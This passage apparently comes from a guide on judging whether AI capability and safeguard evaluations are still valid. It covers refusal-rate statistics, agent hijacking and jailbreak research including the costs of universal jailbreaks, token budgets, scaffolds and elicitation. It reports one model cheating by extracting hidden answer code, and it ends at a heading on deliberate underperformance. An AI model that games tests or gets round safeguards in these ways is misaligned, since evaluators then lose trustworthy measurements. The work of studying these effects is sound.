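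With ten attempts per prompt, the testers would calculate each prompt's refusal rate in May and in July, take the difference, and divide the standard deviation of the 398 differences by √398 to get the standard error of the average difference. They should not treat the 3,980 replies in each run as independent evidence about how Heron handles dangerous requests in general. As *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out, repeated answers to one question are not independent, and counting them as if they were makes the error look too small.

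A reader who has only the published scores can still calculate an upper limit on the noise. Results vary most from run to run when a system refuses a prompt half of the time. If that were true of every prompt, the difference between two sets of ten attempts would have a variance of 2 × 0.25/10 = 0.05 per prompt. The standard error of the change would then be √(0.05/398), or 1.1 points, for the refuse score and √(0.05/144), or 1.9 points, for the permit score. The three large changes in the July rerun are all more than ten times the corresponding limit. Even if SecureBio sent each prompt only once in its autumn runs, the limits would be 3.5 and 5.9 points, and the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 would still be more than twice as large.

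This argument assumes that the attempts within a run are independent, but a technical fault could make that false. BioTIER normally counts an empty reply as a refusal, so server problems at the provider could look like a stricter safeguard. Repeating the test on another day would show whether this had happened. The three judges are also commercial models, and a change in one of them could shift the scores even if the system under test stayed the same. To rule this out, testers can save the old replies and have the current judges regrade them.

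Anyone who tracks many systems will also get false alarms. Tracking twenty models with two scores each requires 40 comparisons a week, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two of them will look significant even if nothing has changed. The evalci software includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

To estimate how much Heron changed on dangerous biology requests in general, beyond these 398, testers also need to account for prompts whose results change together. If the developer retunes a classifier for one topic, the results for prompts on that topic will probably change together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for grouped questions, which adds a term for how much the results within each group change together.

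Topics also matter because a high average refusal rate can hide weak safeguards on one topic. Marshall and colleagues found one topic, which they don't name for safety reasons, where most of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of requests overall but did not reliably refuse 10 of those 12. Someone worried about that topic would learn very little from the overall rate, even if it was recent.

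### Work out which layer changed

The API normally returns a code when a filter outside the model blocks a request, whereas a refusal by the model itself arrives as an ordinary reply. SecureBio records the two kinds of refusal separately, so it can often tell whether the filter or the model has changed.

In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were ordinary replies, but in July almost all of them were blocks by the API. SecureBio takes this as a sign that Google had added or tightened a filter around the model. That is by far the most likely explanation, because retraining the model to refuse more would have produced more ordinary refusals. The filter also seems to have been well targeted, because Gemini still answered nearly all of the harmless questions.

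SecureBio traces both autumn changes to API blocks as well. Evidence from Anthropic supports this for Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released with safeguards similar to those on its Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, four days after SecureBio measured the higher permit score, Anthropic wrote in the model card for a later release that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives since Fable 5.1 came out. Developers have a good commercial reason to reduce false positives, given that Claude Opus 5.5 had been rejecting more than 60% of BioTIER's harmless questions.

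Knowing which layer changed helps readers decide which results to replace. If only the filter changed, the model's capability results remain valid, but the safeguard tests need repeating, including those for any other model behind the same filter. If the model's own refusals changed, the developer may have altered the system prompt or the weights. New weights would put the capability results in doubt too.

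When a filter blocks a request, however, nobody outside the company can see how the model would have replied. Gemini's own refusals could therefore have become weaker or stronger between May and July without affecting its score. Such a change would matter to customers who use the same model through a host with different filters.

### Allow for new attacks

BioTIER consists of direct requests, with no attempt to trick the system. A steady refuse score is evidence that the safeguards still stop people who simply ask, but it provides little evidence about people who have learned how to get around them.

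*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early example of how far the two can diverge, a January 2025 experiment by CAISI, the US government's AI institute (formerly the US AISI). In agent hijacking, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

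CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the test's tasks, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Rerunning the old attacks would still have shown a success rate of about 11%. Rerunning old attacks is still worthwhile because it can reveal that a developer has weakened a safeguard, but it can't show that the safeguard will withstand new ones.

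Repeated attempts also helped attackers. In a separate comparison on five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. That model is long out of date, but a larger exercise about a year later had similar implications. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though success rates differed sharply between models. Attacks developed against well-defended models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A result for a weakly defended system can therefore become outdated because someone has attacked a different, better-defended one.

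By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The increase in expert effort described earlier, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, was for requests about biological weapons, which developers guard against most heavily. UK AISI attributes such gains to adding layers of safeguards and fixing known weaknesses faster. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

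Times like these apply only to the kind of request tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A reader who applied the 5-hour figure to a system's safeguards in general would badly overestimate them.

A developer can also make such a figure obsolete by responding to it. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to a version it has since replaced. The new safeguards are probably better, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from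 verifying the final version.

Developers of open-weight models can't make repairs of this kind to copies that people have already downloaded. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or deflects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests. An unmodified copy should keep doing so indefinitely. But UK AISI notes that anyone running an open-weight model can switch off its filters and remove its trained refusals. The 88.9% average is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can get from the model, though it is a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will see.

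The hours an expert needed to find a jailbreak in 2025 may no longer show how much protection a safeguard gives, because software can now do the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, ranks four models by how much money an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to find, and one for cyber requests alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume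 an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so an attacker with other methods might spend less than $14,000.

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Four weeks earlier, SecureBio had found that its refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use requests was 28 percentage points higher than in May. FAR.AI may have run its tests before Google changed the filter. If it ran them afterwards, the new filter blocked many direct requests, but attackers could still bypass it cheaply.

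## Check whether more compute, tools or a new scaffold has raised capability

Even if a reader has confirmed that the current Heron has the same weights and safeguards as the one in the report, users may get more out of it than the testers did. They may let it work longer on each attempt, give it a debugger, or run it in a scaffold written since the test. The next check compares the test conditions with what users can arrange today.

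### Gains that need no new training run

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the ways in which people improve a model after its initial training. They call these techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples
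- scaffolding, which structures the model's work and passes information between copies of it
- solution choice, in which the model writes many answers and a program picks one
- data, meaning further training on a small set of better examples

The last kind changes the weights a little, and so does training a model to use a tool, but both cost very little compared with building a new model.

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a trivia test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They calculate this "compute-equivalent gain" in four steps:

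1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained efficiently with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

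Epoch AI's summary of the same title reports, as its main finding, gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute for less than 1% of the training cost. But cleaning a set of scientific training data cost about 10% as much as the original training, and some gains were far above 20 times. One estimate put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and many more organisations can afford 1% of that, or $500,000. Some enhancements also make the model more expensive to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and submit the best one gave a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test, but each answer cost 200 times as much as usual.

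Davidson and colleagues used only results from other papers, whose authors had probably tested their techniques where they expected them to work. A technique that raises the score on one test as much as 20 times the training compute would doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with that much compute. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Some of the 2023 techniques are also now part of standard training. Developers train models to reason step by step, so a test of a 2026 model usually includes that gain already.

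The survey still gives a good reason for its main recommendation, which is that developers keep a "safety buffer" by applying protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. This leaves room for later enhancements. Heron's 15-point margin is such a buffer, but the developer can't know whether it is wide enough without some idea of how much Heron would gain from enhancements.

### Larger inference budgets

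The simplest way to get more from a fixed model is often to let it work for longer. Older models used the extra time poorly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that newer models use extra time better on hacking tasks.

AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also used compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so that a model can continue a long task without exceeding the amount of text it can read at once. Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but rose more for the newer ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10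 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times those that testers typically allowed.

An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, Heron's 200 attempts would cost $2,000, so few governments or large developers could cite cost as a reason to set a low limit on a test of that size. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

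AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its regular hacking suite so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt and was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI summarises results on this suite as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is especially rough because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. But a large difference is expected, because a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that agents use the most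 tokens on the tasks that take people longest, even in their most token-efficient successful runs.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same effect in seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no technical skill from the operator. The 59% is probably a relative gain for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on the corporate network with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for the same model.

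### Work out what a larger budget could do

AISI's success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4 points:

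success rate (%) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget / 2 million)

To get from 30% to 50%, the model would need another 3.7 doublings (20/5.4) of its token budget, to roughly 650 million tokens. At the upper end of AISI's prices, an attempt with that budget would cost several hundred dollars.

If Heron's 5% came from attempts of 2 million tokens and Heron followed this line, it would reach the 20% danger threshold after 2.8 doublings, at about 14 million tokens. Each attempt of that length would cost perhaps $20 or less.

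If extended, the line reaches a success rate of 0% at about 1 million tokens and passes 100% at about 400 billion, so it can't hold everywhere. The actual success rate must level off at both ends, but two measurements aren't enough to tell where.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for that point on several tests. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside cybersecurity, using one simple scaffold. They compared results under the budgets that testers usually allow with results under larger ones. The last column below divides each average gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

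| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
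| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small, but the budget for that benchmark rose by only about a third. Per doubling of the budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath estimate rests on just 12 problems. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's hacking tasks, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

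A likely reason for the difference is that extra work helps most when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. An agent that tries an exploit usually learns at once whether it worked, but one that gives medical advice gets no such signal. Some models also stopped using the budget. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a higher cap would not have helped them.

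*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a ceiling on another kind of work, in which agents improve other models through further training. On a school mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. This result alone could fit a log-linear curve, because the second half of any budget is only one doubling. Harder tasks give stronger evidence of a ceiling, because agents used the extra tokens to refine their original strategy but did not find a better one.

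However, a plateau can disappear with the next generation of models. When PaperBench, a test in which agents try to replicate research papers, came out in April 2025, the best models stopped improving their results after a few hours. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make better use of a much larger budget.

### Longer attempts or more of them

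An attacker with 50 million tokens can split them across many attempts. In AISI's hypothetical case, a single attempt using all the tokens succeeds 30% of the time. Splitting them into 25 attempts of 2 million each would give a 72% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, and a lower chance in practice. But some tasks need a long run. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so repeated 2-million-token attempts would fail however many were made.

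Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied this trade-off on 14 open-ended programming and research problems. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens per session. At each budget they rated the agent's best solution so far on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in budget. (Among 11 equally good attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so a group of ten beats the remaining one 10 times out of 11. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points.)

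All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but at the largest budgets all four were gaining less, and starting afresh would have used the tokens better. On a shape-packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. None of the 14 problems was a safety test, but the results suggest that a tester who raises the token cap and allows only one attempt can underestimate what an agent could do with the same number of tokens.

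Most attackers care more about money than tokens, so a lower price per token works like a higher token cap. On the hypothetical line above, each halving of the price adds 5.4 points for the same spending. A 650-million-token attempt costs 13 times as much as a 50-million-token one. The larger attempt would fall to the smaller one's current cost in about 3.7 years if prices halved every year, or about 13 months if they fell tenfold every year.

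An attacker might also try to make up for a weaker model by running it longer. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the stronger one. This works only up to a point, because the models in MIRI's data stopped improving much as inference compute increased, and those trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget.

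### Low scores that a new set-up overturned

Better tools can overturn a result faster than falling prices can. In April 2024, Meta reported low scores for GPT-4 Turbo on exploiting buffer overflows, and by June Project Zero had raised them to the maximum. On a second group of Meta's tests, in which the model has to crash a program by corrupting its memory, Project Zero raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.76, but tools explain only part of that rise.

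Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more consistently, and they discovered that some of the programs contained an unintended easy crash. They removed it and reran the tests with the error detector in place. The new tools made little difference when GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt, raising its score from 0.26 with the original prompt to 0.32, but a substantial difference when it had twenty, raising its score from 0.32 to 0.55.

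The same tools barely helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests in twenty attempts with the tools and 0.19 without them. Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can combine several tools in one attempt. But poor instructions can also lower a score. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when they added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. So a scaffold that fails to help one model may help its successor, and the size of the gain on one is not a reliable estimate of the gain on the other.

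InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles, had a similar history. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it tried, and took this as a sign of weak hacking ability. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agent had solved 81 of 85 after a few weeks of work on the scaffold.

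The jump from about 30% to 95% overstates what the scaffold achieved, because the two teams used different models and slightly different sets of puzzles, and the second team allowed five attempts. Their paper contains a fairer comparison. With the old set-up, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the new one, it solved 79 in five attempts. (The last two of the 81 came from letting a stronger model, o1-preview, do the planning.)

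The new set-up used only ordinary techniques. The agent wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, had common hacking tools already installed and could take 30 turns instead of 10. A setting also forced its output into the right format. The agent solved 8 fewer puzzles without that setting, and 4 fewer with only 10 turns.

Turtayev and colleagues suspected that some answers had been in the models' training data. They told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. Without those nine, the success rate would still be about 95%. GPT-4o probably could have solved most of these puzzles when it was released, so a claim that it could not would have been false from the start.

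Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents, and concluded that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Good scaffolds are also getting easier to use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that some non-technical users may find Claude Code daunting to install, but that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help them.

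### Cases where more tokens and other scaffolds changed little

The best evidence against a large effect from more compute comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models perform long software tasks. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. The model used the extra tokens, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest.

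METR also tried Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI builds for its own models, and the model's time horizon fell to less than an hour. A simple scaffold with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. METR could not run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but there was no sign that its usual scaffold was limiting the model's performance.

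In February, METR (2026) also compared the time horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models' time horizons in its own general-purpose scaffolds. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it recalculated them on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, which is a tie, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary time horizon.

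Companies design these products for people who check on the agent as it works, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. An attacker who supervised the agent might therefore get more from the same scaffold than METR did, so METR's results apply best to fully autonomous use.

METR and AISI probably disagree because they used different tasks. The age of the models can't fully explain the difference, since both tested models from late 2025. For hacking, a cap of 5 million or even 50 million tokens probably understates what a recent model can do. For METR's software tasks, 5 to 8 million tokens captured most of what late-2025 models could do, and the release of a new scaffold isn't enough evidence that an old result is obsolete.

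### What to look for in a report

A good place to start is the cap on each attempt, whether in tokens, turns, hours or dollars. AISI notes that some organisations publish these limits but that the practice is not yet consistent. It also matters which tokens are counted. Some reports count only the tokens that the model writes, while others include everything it reads, and an agent may read the same long record again at every step. METR warns that even its own token counts are not directly comparable across models, because scaffolds and APIs differ.

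Next, see whether the score was still rising at the cap. Reporting the score at the plateau is common practice, but as METR (2026) points out in a note on measures of ability, it doesn't work if the curve never flattens. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure that needs only the score at the cap and the score at half the cap:

slope = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in budget at the current rate. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as close to flat. In AISI's hypothetical case, the slope is about 18, so the 30% is a lower bound and a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

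The number of attempts matters as much as their length, as does whether the score averages all attempts or counts any success as a pass. Some tests also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Hackers usually get this kind of feedback, so a hacking test that withholds it may understate the risk.

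AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the token cap and number of attempts for the corporate network and for the harder hacking challenges, where it allowed five attempts of up to 50 million tokens. The report says that performance on the network was still rising at the cap and would probably improve further with more tokens. The model's completion rate therefore applies to that token budget, and readers can expect a higher rate with a larger one.

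Finally, a reader should check whether the evaluation report lists the tools and describes the scaffold, including how it handles long records and whether a person could step in. The reader can then check whether the testers had an equivalent of each new tool. If Heron's report mentions a code browser and a Python interpreter but no debugger, someone should rerun the test with a debugger before relying on the 5%.

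## Check how hard the testers tried

Two teams can test the same model with the same tools and token budget and still get different scores because one put more work into elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score the testers got and the highest score anyone could get. Heron's first team got 5% and its second team got 26%, so the first team's gap was at least 21 percentage points, and a third team might find it was wider.

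*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is only about one test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the model's abilities. Heron's inability claim is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

### What strong effort includes

Refusals can hide an ability completely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that ended the refusals and also made the model better at biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

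*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing, and possibly training them further on the capability of concern. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

Testers should also allow several attempts, but how many are enough depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for vulnerabilities. On a live system, each failure risks discovery, so needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to go unnoticed.

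An expert should then read the failed runs. METR did this for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage, so the comparison between the two models was still valid even though both figures had been too low. METR notes that this procedure is biased, because a reviewer who reads only failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score.

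Checking how a model succeeded can lower its measured score. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if METR counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and a reader who saw only one of them would badly misjudge how much the test established.

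Outside testers also depend on the developer, which usually knows the model better than they do. METR asks developers for written assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not independently verify these statements, which cover only what OpenAI knew at the time. If OpenAI had found a much better technique a month later, the result would have been out of date even though the assurance was still true.

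METR had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. This makes it harder for Anthropic to leave something out by accident, although the company still chooses which documents to share.

Testers often have little time as well. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Eight days in, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

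### Two experiments that measured the gap

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small fixed budget, without help from people or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the same InterCode-CTF puzzles as Turtayev and colleagues. They dropped 10 unsolvable puzzles and used 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. The budget was eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, costing less than $36 in total.

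The researchers compared five kinds of change:

- more attempts
- more turns per attempt
- prompts that the model revised after failing
- training on the model's own successful solutions
- a workflow that the model redesigned

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles in one attempt. The best option within the budget raised this to at least 81%, or about eight more puzzles, a relative gain of more than 40%.

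Revising the prompt helped most, so most of the gain came without changing the model's weights. Part of that gain came from trying again, which a test that already allows ten attempts would have counted. Training on only 33 successful solutions also improved results on puzzles the model had not seen, but preparing and checking such training quickly uses up a small budget.

These gains also depend on the target. An attacker with a copy of a program can retry as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations. Their figure probably underestimates what a real attacker could gain in the first situation, because they allowed no outside help and used simple methods.

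In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a much richer attacker, one with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Before OpenAI released the weights in August 2025, they used the company's most effective internal methods to train a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b for biology and, separately, for hacking.

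The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, both because it stopped refusing and because it became more capable. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3.

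The hacking scores barely changed. The trained model did slightly better on the professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss solved any of five simulated networks without hints. None of the other methods that OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which its earlier training had already targeted at length.

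Different starting points explain much of why $36 of spending produced a large gain in Wei and colleagues' study while OpenAI's best methods produced almost none in its own study. Wei and colleagues started from a single attempt by an agent that nobody had tuned for the task. OpenAI's model had already gone through extensive training as an agent, and OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, both before and after the extra training. The size of an elicitation gap depends on how good the first measurement was, so readers can't assume either figure holds for other models.

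The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. It had not given those other models the same training, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than the study shows. This somewhat strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, but not the claim that it is below "High". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small amount of training data and simple scaffolds.

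METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. In METR's view, OpenAI implemented five of the six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. The review's scope was narrow because OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days.

It also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights, which others then build on. This could happen a year after release, without the start-up intending any harm, so it matters a good deal to how long the result stays valid.

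METR's remaining concern is that OpenAI did not share its thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it told METR that it had internal, pre-registered ones. Outsiders can see how much the extra training raised the scores, but without the thresholds they can't work out how much safety margin was left.

### Add a margin or train the model

The amount of elicitation needed depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% on this point for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The reviewers wanted the company to state what those resources are and how much compute it uses for fine-tuning. Without such figures, a reader can't tell whether the testers matched the resources of a student with a laptop or those of a well-funded criminal group.

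Once testers have done what they can, they may add a safety buffer for what they missed, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a buffer, limiting how long results stay valid, or both. It also says that when a model is a small step up from an earlier one, developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain. This assumes the new model will respond to elicitation as the old one did, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo responded differently to Project Zero's tools.

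The size of the margin also depends on how one carries a gain over from one test to another. Suppose Heron's developer wants to use the improvement that Wei and colleagues found, from 58% to 81%:

| Assumption about the gain | Heron's 5% becomes |
|---|---|
| The success rate rises by 40% of its value | 7% |
| The odds of success roughly triple | 14% |
| The success rate rises by 23 percentage points | 28% |

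The first two results are below the 20% danger threshold and the third is well above it. Using odds at least avoids predicting success rates above 100%. But Wei and colleagues tested one model on fairly easy puzzles, and their results give no reason to think the gain would carry over to Heron on any of these scales. Developers who add a margin should state which scale they used and why.

Testers can replace some of this guesswork with a measurement by training the model on the task. This assumes that they can train it at least as well as an attacker could and that their training tasks resemble the dangerous one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Testers also can't use techniques that haven't been invented yet, so they still need to add a margin to the trained model's results, though perhaps a smaller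 one.

Training can also overstate the risk, because it may teach the model something new. Heron's score after training is the relevant one if users can download the weights and retrain the model themselves. If they can't retrain it, that score is higher than any they could get from it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

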